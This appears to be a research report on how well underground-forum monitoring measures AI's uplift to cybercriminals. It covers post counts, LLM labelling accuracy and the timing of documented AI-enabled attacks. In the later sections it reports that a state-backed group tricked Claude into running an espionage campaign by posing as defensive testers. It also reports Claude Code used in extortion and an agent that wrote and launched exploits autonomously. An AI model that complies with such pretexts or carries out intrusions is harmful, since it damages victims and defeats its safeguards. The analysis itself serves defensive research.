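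Most of this can be true at once. Imagine a forum with 1,000 members, none of whom use AI. Of these, 100 can produce a working program, and each finishes four a month. A year later, 800 members use AI every week. The original 100 programmers now finish five programs a month each, and ten other members finish one each. Monthly output has risen by just over a quarter, from 400 programs to 510, and the number of people who can produce a program has risen by 10%, from 100 to 110. A company could correctly report that AI use was widespread, and a criminologist could correctly report that few people had gained a new ability.

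The two sides are also partly describing different people and different periods. Hughes and colleagues studied the ordinary cybercrime underground and excluded states and serious organised crime. Google's findings draw on misuse of its own model, Gemini, and of other companies' tools, which may involve groups that never post on a forum. Dupont and colleagues were describing the first half of 2025 when they wrote that malicious AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". A year later the Cambridge-led researchers themselves reported mass adoption of AI coding, so the two sides now disagree little about routine use.

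The sources still disagree about what happens out of public view. SiliconANGLE reports that many of criminals' AI tools have disappeared from public view and that criminals now run customised models with the guardrails removed. The academics found that members of ordinary forums were disappointed with such models. Counting posts can't resolve this disagreement, because tools that have left public view produce few posts. Flashpoint also collects material from encrypted channels and attackers' infrastructure, which may be better evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

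Routine use of AI can increase harm even when it gives offenders no new abilities. A fraudster who could already write a convincing message may now send a hundred. Dupont and colleagues mention early evidence from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis that AI tools make online scams larger and more profitable, but they want more data on whether this is true of offenders in general or only of a small group of innovators. It is also hard to tell whether the tools cause the growth, since the largest operations can most easily afford them.

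Routine use also matters for early warning. Once thousands of offenders have a coding agent installed and know how to use it, a better model can give them new abilities on the day of its release. They won't need to ask a forum how it works. Forum members took more than three years after ChatGPT's release to adopt AI coding on a large scale, but we shouldn't expect the same delay with each new model.

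### What the studies could have detected

Both academic studies depend largely on members' accounts of their own experience, which can be far off. In an experiment from early 2025 that Hughes and colleagues cite, software developers thought AI tools would make them faster, but took 19% longer to finish their tasks with them. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the gap between what the developers believed and what the experiment measured still matters. If most forum members err in the same direction, reading more posts will not correct the error.

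The number of threads read limits what the researchers could have noticed. If 1% of the 97,895 threads described a real new ability, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, there would be about 98 such threads, and the sample would miss all of them about three times in four. The AI-picked threads and the 20,000 extra discussions improve these odds considerably, mainly for uses that members discussed openly and that a reader would recognise. The study is therefore unlikely to have missed a change that many members were talking about, but it could have missed a method known to a few dozen people.

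Monitoring forums can also miss activity that is known to exist. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that defenders have seen criminals use fake voices and video to defraud companies, but members of the forums they studied mostly discussed news reports of such frauds and speculated about them. The researchers infer that more professional groups commit these frauds. In this rough test, the method failed, because someone who read only the forum posts would have thought that this kind of fraud was still an idea. Sophos likewise accepts that some offenders may be exploring AI without joining the discussion.

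Researchers could learn more from signs that don't depend on how members judge themselves. They could record the price of a standard programming job every month, or count how many first-time sellers offer a tool that buyers later confirm works. They could also follow individual members. It would be fairly good evidence of uplift if members went from asking beginners' questions to selling well-reviewed programs within three months much more often after a new model came out than before. Hughes and colleagues grouped and read threads, and Dupont and colleagues rated the skill of conversations. Neither study tracked individual members, so neither could show whether any particular person had become more capable.

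## Who is missing from the forums, and how posts are miscounted

Analysts see only what some offenders choose to write, in places that someone has managed to copy. Software then searches and sorts the copies, and a researcher or company turns the results into a finding or a number. Errors enter at every step, some making AI uplift look smaller than it is and others making it look larger.

### Which way each bias runs

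The table gives the likely effect of each bias on an analyst who takes the posts at face value.

| Source of bias | Apparent uplift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open boards are easier to copy than vetted ones | Usually smaller | Skilled offenders are under-represented |
| States and organised groups rarely post | Smaller | Their gains leave no posts |
| Deals move to private chats | Smaller | Outsiders see the advert but not the result |
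| Searches miss slang and other languages | Smaller | Relevant posts never reach the analyst |
| Members move to Telegram and Discord | Smaller on forums, larger in counts that include Telegram | Conversation disappears, while repeated adverts pile up |
| Police close forums | Smaller at first, sometimes larger later | Posts stop, then members repost elsewhere |
| Offenders hide methods that work | Smaller | Failures are over-represented |
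| Undercover analysts pose as criminals | Larger | Their questions look like demand |
| Fraudulent sellers advertise fake tools | Larger | The tools don't exist or don't work |
| Members post text written by AI | Larger | There are more posts, and beginners sound like experts |
| Threads repeat the news | Larger | One event can produce many posts |

Most of the biases that make uplift look smaller come from people missing from the forums, while most of those that make it look larger come from extra posts, so they don't cancel out. Counting posts tends to overestimate how many offenders are using AI. Reading posts for credible accounts of new abilities tends to underestimate what the most capable offenders can do. This helps explain why security companies, which mostly publish counts, reach such different conclusions from academics, who mostly read the posts.

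The effect of relying on open boards depends on who gains most from AI. Biasini describes logs from coding tools on attackers' own machines, which suggest that skilled attackers gain most. If beginners gained more, a collection full of beginners' posts would make uplift look larger.

Forum closures can distort a trend in both directions. BreachForums supplied 27 of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues analysed. According to the security company ZeroFox (2026), that forum was repeatedly disrupted and allegedly seized by police during 2025, and many of its users moved to a near-copy called DarkForums. If an analyst collects posts from the old forum until it closes and starts on the new one three months later, the count of AI posts drops and then jumps, even if the same people were discussing AI throughout. Members who register again look like newcomers, and their old adverts look like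 new ones. Sanchez Martine (2026) writes in *Active dark web monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI* that new forums emerge so quickly after seizures that continuous monitoring is difficult.

Undercover analysts may mislead one another. Several companies watch the same boards, so one company's analyst may ask a seller for a price, and another's may record the question as demand.

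News coverage can create a similar loop. A security company publishes a report on a criminal chatbot, newspapers cover it, forum members discuss the coverage, and the company then counts their threads as evidence of growing interest. In January 2025, for example, XSS members were discussing GhostGPT because it had been in the news.

AI-written posts are evidence only that members use AI to write posts. Hughes and colleagues found members using chatbots to produce long, bullet-pointed guides to basic security, hoping to build a reputation. Some administrators added official chatbots that expanded on news bulletins, and many members objected. On one forum there were signs that the owner was banning strong critics, which may partly explain the approval that remained. Fluent AI text also makes it harder to judge members' skill by how knowledgeable they sound, which was the basis for the ratings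 in the study by Dupont and colleagues.

### How openly members write about crime

In *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum*, Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues (2026) measured how much members reveal in public. They used a leaked database from the forum Nulled, which holds about 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 users from January 2015 to May 2016. They had a language model sort the opening posts of about 121,000 threads into four groups.

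| Label | Share of opening posts | Average replies |
|---|---|---|
| Crime-related | 25.6% | 58 |
| Grey (possibly criminal, depending on context) | 40.7% | 33 |
| Benign | 30.0% | 12 |
| Unclear | 3.7% | 15 |

Of the users who started threads, 37.5% wrote at least one crime-related opening post. That label covered offering, seeking or sharing illegal goods and criminal knowledge, as well as confessing to an offence, so a request for help with a piece of malware counted. Only about 11% of users started a thread, and the researchers did not label replies.

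Fewer than a third of members began with a crime-related thread, and those who changed level usually moved one level at a time, from benign to grey or from grey to crime-related. If members write about AI in the same way, an analyst who waits for an openly criminal post may notice a member's interest long after it began.

The database also recorded who sent private messages to whom. About 46% of thread starters had sent at least one, and sending them was more strongly associated with writing more grey posts than with writing more crime-related posts. Hoheisel and colleagues suggest that vague posts may let sellers attract customers while keeping plausible deniability. They also found that every group sent at least half of its private messages to people who mainly wrote grey posts, though this is less striking given that those people made up about 46% of the users in the comparison.

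Many uses of AI would probably count as grey or benign. Someone who asks how to fix a script that sends bulk email might be running a shop or committing fraud. A search limited to openly criminal posts would miss many offenders who use AI for ordinary programming, while a search for all AI posts would include hobbyists and people with honest jobs.

The study found that even on Nulled, a forum known for crime, most people who started threads never wrote an openly criminal one. But it covers only one forum, and its data predates modern chatbots, so it doesn't show how open offenders are about AI now.

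### What two collections cover

Most of the academic evidence on AI and underground forums comes from two collections, Cambridge's CrimeBB and Flare's.

| | CrimeBB | Flare |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 100 million posts and chat messages | About 150,000 posts a day, plus more than 87,000 Telegram channels |
| Period | More than 15 years | Forums since 2017 |
| Coverage in the AI studies | Open forums, including some reachable through Tor | Open and vetted forums |
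| Search method | Keywords | A question typed into an AI search tool |
| Threads kept | 97,895 up to the end of 2025 | 163 |

At its November 2025 rate, Flare would collect 100 million posts in about 22 months. It also covers vetted boards, where more of the skilled offenders are. CrimeBB's advantages are that it has a longer history and that other academics can repeat the work.

A study may examine only part of the collection it draws on. Dupont and colleagues had access to Flare's data, which includes posts from Telegram and HackForums, but none of their 163 threads came from either. Five forums supplied about five-sixths of the threads. The findings therefore describe conversations on 21 forums in early 2025 and don't cover the 87,000 Telegram channels in Flare's collection.

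The two studies also used different search methods and rules for excluding threads. When their results differ, the cause may be the forums, the dates or the methods. Researchers could separate these causes by drawing random samples from both collections for the same months and having the same people label both samples.

### How posts become a number

Hughes and colleagues looked for posts about AI by searching for product names and general terms, including "AI", "prompt" and "model". Threads from before November 2022 made up 88% of the results. Some of these may have discussed older kinds of machine learning, but "model" also matches phone models and people who pose for photographs.

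Keyword searches also miss posts. All the general terms on the list were English, so the search would not find a Russian post about a "neiroset" (neural network) unless the thread also contained one of the listed terms. Slang causes the same problem within a language. Flare's tools can search and translate other languages, but Dupont and colleagues warn that these tools may still miss or misread jargon.

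Hughes and colleagues then used a topic model, which converts each thread into a list of numbers representing its meaning and groups threads with similar numbers. Each topic needed at least ten threads, and threads that didn't fit a topic were left unsorted. When the researchers checked the results for six boards devoted to AI on one site, they found that the model had left 43.7% of the threads unsorted.

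If the same share of AI threads went unsorted everywhere, every 100 threads in the AI topics would represent about 178 actual AI threads. But multiplying all the counts by 1.78 would not correct a trend, because the error probably changes over time. The software can't give a new subject its own topic until it has ten threads, and new subjects start with only a few. The threads most useful for early warning are therefore among the most likely to go unsorted.

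Language models can label threads one at a time, but their error rates vary a great deal from task to task.

| Study | Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Choose one of five labels for a thread's connection to AI coding | Researchers' impressions from reading | About 80% of the selected threads were relevant, but the detailed labels were almost always wrong |
| Hoheisel and colleagues | Label an opening post crime-related, grey, benign or unclear | 100 posts | 83% accuracy |
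| Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues | Summarise a day's conversation and extract nine facts, such as whether someone is selling something | More than 700 conversations | 96% average accuracy |

Hughes and colleagues used a label for people whom AI had helped to overcome a barrier, which is close to the definition of uplift. The model gave this label to 106 threads. When the researchers read the threads, they found that the detailed labels were useless, but an analyst who relied on the labels could easily have reported 106 cases of uplift. An early check of 100 threads had looked acceptable because fewer than five had either of the two labels that mattered most.

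The 80% figure also covers only the threads that the model selected. The model put the remaining 95,292 threads, or 97% of the collection, in the "other" category, and the figure doesn't show how many of those were relevant.

The 96% figure comes from Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*. They tested a system built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on conversations from XSS, Exploit and RAMP. Three of the six researchers worked for Flare. Dupont and colleagues cite the result in support of Flare's tools, but the researchers didn't test whether the system could identify conversations about AI or tell whether AI had helped anyone. They also chose the conversations beforehand, so the test couldn't measure how many relevant threads a search would miss.

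High accuracy is easy when the program is looking for something rare. Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues give the example of 500 messages, eight of which mention a certain kind of flaw. A program that always answers "no" would be 98.4% accurate but find none of the eight. The researchers therefore also reported precision, which was as low as 75% for one question, and recall, which was as low as 68% for another.

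Even those figures could be too optimistic for everyday monitoring, because the researchers had added conversations so that each yes-or-no question had enough examples of both answers. When deciding whether attackers were already using a flaw, the system found 94% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the others. If only 1% of a forum's conversations were real cases, then out of 10,000 conversations it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag about 243, so only 28% of its alarms would be right.

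The system also mistook news for current activity. One forum member described police catching an officer who sold fake certificates, and the system recorded this as a sale. It processed long threads one day at a time, so it could miss a sale that unfolded over several days or count the same sale more than once.

Longer texts may cause further errors. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) argues that some impressive results depended on very short texts, which in one case averaged 163 words. It also warns that a model can give different answers about the same report. Consistent answers can also be wrong. When Hoheisel and colleagues ran their model ten times on the same 100 threads, its answers agreed 95% of the time on average, compared with its accuracy of 83%.

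Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 or the small model that Hughes and colleagues used. But accuracy at recognising a sale wouldn't show whether they could recognise uplift, which often requires knowing what the writer could do before. Even a human reader may be unable to tell that from the thread.

### What Flashpoint's 22 million counts

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted more than 22 million posts "discussing or advertising AI for criminal-related activities" in the first half of the year. This is a count of posts rather than people, tools or attacks. Flashpoint said it had analysed more than 3.9 petabytes of data, but nobody can work out what share of posts were about AI without the total number of posts in the same sources.

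Flashpoint's counts have also changed too abruptly to reflect criminal behaviour alone. The earliest figure in the table comes from the trade site Enterprise Security Tech.

| Period | AI-related posts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Over 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 |
| December 2025 | Over 6 million | 6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22 million | 3.7 million |
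| September 2026 | 8.8 million | 8.8 million |
| October 2026 | 17.4 million | 17.4 million |

Flashpoint described the 1,500% increase in December as a sign that criminals were moving rapidly from experiments to working systems. Yet the monthly average for the next six months was about 40% lower than the December count. It is unlikely that criminals' use of AI rose sixteenfold in one month and then fell so much. A burst of advertising, a new data source or a change in search terms could produce such a jump.

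Flashpoint's monthly *AI Threat Report* acknowledges some of these problems: sellers repeat adverts across many channels, posts don't represent separate people or offers, and its search terms change over time. In October 2026 it counted 13.6 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram, up from 6.3 million in September. If the overall totals include these adverts, Telegram accounts for about 85% of the increase that month.

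One seller can greatly inflate such a count. A program that posts the same advert every hour in 500 channels produces 360,000 posts in a 30-day month, almost as many as Flashpoint counted in November 2025. In October, the overall total nearly doubled, but posts about using AI to defeat online identity checks fell by 11%.

Flashpoint also reports that criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines and need public forums less. That may be true, but it makes post counts harder to interpret. If more posts are a sign that criminals are adopting AI, and fewer posts are a sign that they have adopted it and now post less, no count could be evidence against adoption. To test the idea, Flashpoint would have to say in advance which posts should become rarer and which more common.

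People who repeat these figures can misstate what was counted. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) describes the 22 million posts as discussions "involving criminal AI toolkits", but the original count covered any discussion or advertising of AI for crime. The OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the 1,500% rise in posts as a 1,500% surge in "AI-enabled cybercrime". Researchers who used that database to check whether forum talk predicts harm could end up comparing forum posts with the same posts mislabelled as crime.

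### What Bitsight's 67% counts

Bitsight's 67% rise comes from 16 forums, a narrower and steadier source. According to Pogorelec, the figure combines mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read) and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Prompt injection is a way to attack other people's AI systems, and ordinary developers use the protocol every day, so many of these mentions may have nothing to do with AI making criminals more capable.

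Pogorelec gives the percentage but not the number of mentions. A 67% rise could easily be chance if mentions went from 12 to 20, but not if they went from 1,200 to 2,000. Bitsight drew on thousands of posts, which makes the larger numbers more plausible. AI-related discussion overall rose by 45%, so if both figures cover the same posts, agents and the related subjects increased their share of it by only about 15%.

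Bitsight compared its AI counts with ordinary crime terms on the same forums. Mentions of phishing and ransomware fell while mentions of AI rose, so more posting overall or better data collection would not easily explain the rise. Flashpoint's monthly report makes no such comparison.

Bitsight has also acknowledged that collection affects some of its other counts. It gathered 2.9 billion sets of stolen login details in 2024, up from 2.2 billion in 2023. The company accepted that better collection could explain the increase, though it believed the true number had risen too, according to a copy of its post on SecuritySenses. When its count of data breaches fell by 41% in 2025, it warned that gaps in reporting were a likely cause, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

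### Better measures

Counting people is usually better than counting posts. In the Nulled data, the most active 9% of thread starters wrote about 42% of the crime-related opening posts. An analyst should therefore count each account that describes using AI only once per month, then divide the total by the number of accounts active that month. Suppose a forum shrinks from 10,000 active members to 5,000, while the number who describe using AI falls from 500 to 400. The count has fallen by 20%, but the rate has risen from 5% to 8%. This rate is still approximate, because one person can have several accounts.

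Measuring trends also requires a fixed set of forums and search terms. When a forum closes or a new product name appears, the analyst can run the old and new searches side by side for a few months. If the new search finds twice as many posts in the same month, the analyst knows the change of method caused the jump.

Random samples can show how common a kind of post is, provided analysts weight them correctly. Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, such as forums or languages, and draws at random from each. For example, a vetted board might have 5,000 threads and an open one 95,000. An analyst reads 300 from each and finds working uses of AI in 30 of the vetted threads and three of the open ones. Combining the samples without weighting puts the overall share at 5.5%, but weighting each board by its size gives about 1.5%. Sampling the vetted board heavily is still worthwhile,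 because a simple random sample of 600 threads would include only about 30 from that board.

A random sample can also reveal what a language model has missed. If researchers read a random 300 of the 95,292 threads that the model labelled "other" and found none relevant, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of those threads, or roughly 950, are relevant. Missing as many as 950 would still be a lot compared with the roughly 2,100 relevant threads among those the model selected.

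Prices are harder to inflate than posts, at least when buyers actually pay them. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of abusive AI-generated images as a sign of how well guardrails work. If people could easily make such images themselves, they would have little reason to pay a specialist. Analysts could do the same for malware or fake documents, comparing their prices with those of goods that AI is unlikely to affect. They would have to allow for changes in quality and the number of sellers.

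Disputes over failed goods could show whether AI tools are improving. If complaints fell from 20 to five per 100 sales, while the rate for similar products without AI stayed the same, the AI tools would probably be working better. The number of complaints alone would be misleading, because a popular product can attract more complaints than a worse one that few people buy. Analysts would therefore need sales records, which may exist on forums that hold buyers' money until delivery.

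Repeat purchases are even better evidence. Researchers might learn how many customers renewed from the payment data in the 2026 WormGPT breach, but they would first have to decide whether they could lawfully and ethically use stolen personal data. Where there are no payment records, a seller's history can help. Sophos noted that the member who announced Leak Bazaar had written more than 400 posts and received more than 600 positive reactions over four years. That history makes a quick fraud less likely, but it doesn't show that the new product works.

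Researchers could use leaked private chats from criminal groups to estimate how much forum monitoring misses. The internal chats of the ransomware group Black Basta, leaked in February 2025, cover about a year when ChatGPT was already widely available. Researchers could list every use of AI that such a group discussed in private, then search the forums for earlier or simultaneous posts about the same methods. Finding three out of ten would suggest that monitoring misses roughly 70% of such uses. Analysts otherwise have to guess this share when they interpret silence on the forums. A reliable figure would require several leaks, because one group's habits may be unusual and a leak may leave out messages.

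## Whether forum talk came before documented AI-enabled attacks

Leaked chats are rare, but investigators have published accounts of several attacks in which offenders used AI. An analyst can search for earlier forum posts that gave warning of these attacks. Four accounts are detailed enough to make this worthwhile. Anthropic published two of them, in August and November 2025, and Google published the other two, in May and November 2026.

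Some forum traces of an attack are specific to it, such as an advert for the tool that the attacker later used. Others are general and show only that members were discussing the same kind of method. Defenders could act on a specific trace, but a general one could at most lead them to expect more attacks of that kind.

### Four documented cases

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal operation it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running programs, to work inside victims' networks. The operation hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic closed the accounts and built a screening tool to catch similar activity sooner. But the attacker had already reached all 17 organisations,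 as Tenable (2025) notes, so Anthropic's monitoring also came too late for them.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which had tricked Claude by presenting the work as a security firm's defensive testing. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

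The May 2026 case is a planned attack that may never have taken place. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that prominent criminals were preparing to break into many systems at once through a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably also hindered it.

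Google inferred with high confidence that AI had helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, because their code was laid out like a textbook example and included an invented severity score. It did not believe that they had used its own model, Gemini. According to The Next Web, Google says the group has "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". AI may therefore have made capable attackers faster rather than turned beginners into attackers.

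In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using multi-agent frameworks, programs that coordinate several AI agents, in real intrusions. One of these, called exploit_agent, was on an exposed server along with data stolen from victims. It worked out flaws in web software from newly published fixes, then wrote and ran attack code without human involvement. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that comments in a configuration file were in Russian and that one described the system as a pilot. The victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

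In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) does not say how many break-ins succeeded. The server also held scripts for other kinds of attack, so some of the stolen data may have come from those attacks.

| Reported | Actor | What the AI contributed | How investigators found it | Earliest known forum trace | Did the trace lead or lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
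| August 2025 | A criminal (GTG-2002) | Work inside victims' networks | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service | No specific trace found. Members were already discussing Claude in early 2025. | General interest led |
| November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002) | Most of the operation, by Anthropic's estimate | Anthropic's monitoring of its own service | None found | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Established criminals | Help in finding and exploiting a zero-day | Google's research into attackers | No specific trace found. Members debated AI that finds flaws in April 2026. | Unknown, because Google did not say when the criminals found the flaw |
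| November 2026 | An unnamed Russian-speaking operator | Attack code, written and launched automatically | An exposed server | No specific trace found. Talk of AI agents rose from February to August 2026. | General talk led this case but lagged earlier attacks with agents |

### Did the talk come first?

The blanks in the table are weak evidence that no specific traces existed. The investigators were describing attacks, not searching forums, and they often cannot connect an intruder with a forum pseudonym. If half of such attackers left a specific trace, the chance of four blanks in a row would be about 6% if investigators recognised every trace, and about 66% if they recognised only one in five.

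General traces are easier to find but can be almost meaningless. Forum members have been discussing chatbots and crime since late 2022, so that talk came before every AI-enabled attack since then, but many other attacks that people feared never happened.

Comparing talk about coding agents with attacks that used them is more informative. The extortion campaign was in the summer of 2025. Forum members had named Claude in 12 of the 163 threads that Dupont and colleagues collected from January to July 2025. Members of open forums began using Claude for coding in large numbers only in January 2026, and Bitsight's count of posts about agents and related subjects rose between February and August. The FBI later dated attacks with ARTEX, a multi-agent framework, to August 2026 or earlier.

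On these dates, widespread forum talk about agents came about half a year after the first documented attack and before a broader wave of attacks. This fits the pattern in which a few skilled people use a method privately before others discuss it. But the talk may not have come before the broader wave, which could have started well before the FBI noticed it. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen a suspected Chinese-linked attacker use two similar frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform.

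Public code may have given earlier warning than the forums. ARTEX, CAIRN, PentAGI and HexStrike AI are open-source tools for security testing, so defenders could examine them without infiltrating a forum. Most testing tools never become popular with attackers, though, so an alarm about each new one would usually be false. Official warnings came later still. Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, published their advice to defenders, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on 30 October. The FBI issued its alert two weeks later, about three months after the earliest attacks it described.

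Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developers' login details more than doubled in 2026, according to Google's findings as reported in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Growing criminal demand could explain the rise, but so could a shortage of stolen accounts or newer models being worth more to everyone. Because prices and attacks rose in the same year, the price increase looks more like a concurrent sign of attacks than an early warning.

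### What AI companies can see

Anthropic discovered the extortion and espionage campaigns through data on misuse of its platform. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how the company turns such data into findings. Automated safeguards and human investigators identify accounts that break Anthropic's rules. The researchers took 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and summarised what each had done. They then matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

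Data on requests to Claude covers people who never post on a forum. It also shows which part of an attack they wanted help with. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. An AI company may see the preparations before any victim does and can close the account, while a forum reader can usually only pass on a warning.

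The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, though they accept that better detection may have contributed.

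The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. Claude also graded the technical skill that forms part of the score. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may over-represent busy users. If Anthropic's filters began blocking beginners before they left much of a record, the share of risky accounts in the sample could rise without any change in attackers' behaviour.

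The study's researchers found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a person's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. But in the forum studies and in logs from attackers' machines, skilled people got much better results from AI. These findings are compatible because a beginner can ask for something very dangerous and still fail to use it. The score reflects what people asked for and what harm could follow, while the logs show how well the finished programs worked.

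Data on misuse from AI platforms leaves out a lot of activity. Anthropic can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, or with other companies' services. Google's records of Gemini use would not have revealed the May 2026 plot if, as Google believes, the criminals used a different model. The November framework was connected to several commercial models and to others that ran locally, so each company could have seen only part of the framework's activity. Google has also found attackers using public tools that spread requests across many accounts at several AI companies, which makes it harder for any one company to notice a pattern.

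Outsiders also see only the cases that companies publish, and a company may prefer cases that are striking or that show its safeguards working. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group codes under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, far more than the few operations that became widely known. Anthropic argued in its August 2025 report that its cases probably reflect how people misuse all leading models. That is plausible for commercial models with similar abilities, but offenders who want to avoid monitoring may behave differently and choose other tools.

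### The dispute over the espionage report

Critics complained that Anthropic's espionage report lacked the evidence that security companies usually publish after an intrusion, such as file fingerprints, internet addresses and logs. Other defenders therefore couldn't search their own networks for the same attacker, and outsiders couldn't check the attribution to China or the claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic also stood to benefit from the story, which made its model look capable and its monitoring effective.

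Seven months later, Guru and colleagues described the operation in more detail. The group had connected Claude to open-source testing tools and used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. The operation differed because Claude chained the steps together and decided what to try next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of the data. These details partly address the critics' objections. Fingerprints of public tools would have been of limited use, since legitimate testers run the same files. But internet addresses and logs could still have helped, and the new details come from the company whose account the critics doubted.

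Google's analysts saw other suspected Chinese-linked attackers connect AI agents to similar tools. This gives some independent support and makes an attack of this kind credible, but it doesn't confirm the percentage, which is also hard to interpret. If Claude took 900 routine steps and people took 100, Claude took 90% of the steps, but the operation could still have depended on a few human decisions. For comparison with forum talk, whether the attack had happened by November 2025 matters more than the percentage.

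### A measure that doesn't depend on talk

Counts of exploited software flaws can be used to check both the forums and the AI companies, because an attack can leave evidence even if nobody mentions AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares the first eight months of 2026 with 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the monthly averages in the first two rows below. The third row is the difference.

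| Flaws that attackers exploited | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws already public or fixed | 2.5 | 7 |

Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in the news outlet The Record. Flaws that were already public account for about 60% of the increase in the monthly average. Google's researchers think AI tools may have made it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, which is what exploit_agent was built to do.

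The evidence on zero-days is less clear. Attackers exploited 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or between 6.5 and 8.3 a month (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*). The 2026 average is higher, at 11 a month, but attackers used 22 in August alone. If the average includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, only a little more than the 7.5 in 2025. The August increase could be the start of a trend or the result of a few unusually productive campaigns.

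AI could also have increased exploitation without any attacker using it, by helping researchers find flaws that attackers exploited after they were published. The number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because researchers were using AI to look for them. For example, an AI research agent called Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within a week.

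The counts also have gaps. Google Threat Intelligence Group includes only the exploitation it knows about and revises its figures as it learns of past incidents, so the most recent months may be undercounted. A flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one organisation or ten thousand. Google can usually attribute an attack to AI only when the attacker leaves signs of it. In Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), a Google analyst said there were probably many more AI-made zero-days than the company could trace. That is likely, because an attacker can remove the comments that reveal AI use from a program in minutes, but the analyst's statement doesn't indicate how many there are.

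Exploitation rose during roughly the same months covered by Bitsight's counts of AI talk. The overlap is too short to tell whether talk or exploitation increased first. The result would also have depended on the search terms, since Bitsight's counts rose for AI agents and fell for ransomware.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

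Warnings from defenders' research and a leak prompted action without any need to see criminals discussing the flaws first. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Organisations that waited for the official fix therefore had at most five days before the first known successful attack. The absence of mass attacks may mean that the warnings worked, or that the flaws were harder to exploit widely than people feared.

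Within days of the fixes, people published hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited the flaws. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Anyone who measured danger by counting attack code would have seen a surge made up mostly of useless programs.

This flood of useless demonstration code undermines one of the better signals from earlier research. In Almukaynizi's data from 2015 and 2016, demonstration code gave more timely warning than forum mentions, but even a plausible demonstration took some skill to write then. If a chatbot can now produce a convincing but useless one in seconds, analysts need to run the code safely before they treat it as a warning, and they may not have time to do so when attackers can strike within five days.

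### Why the forums could look unchanged

Hughes and colleagues found no fundamental change in the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. This can be true even if all four cases happened as Anthropic and Google described. They did not study states or serious organised crime, which excludes the espionage group and probably the criminals behind the zero-day. The last posts they studied date from 10 July 2026, before the attacks that the FBI described and Google's report of exploit_agent.

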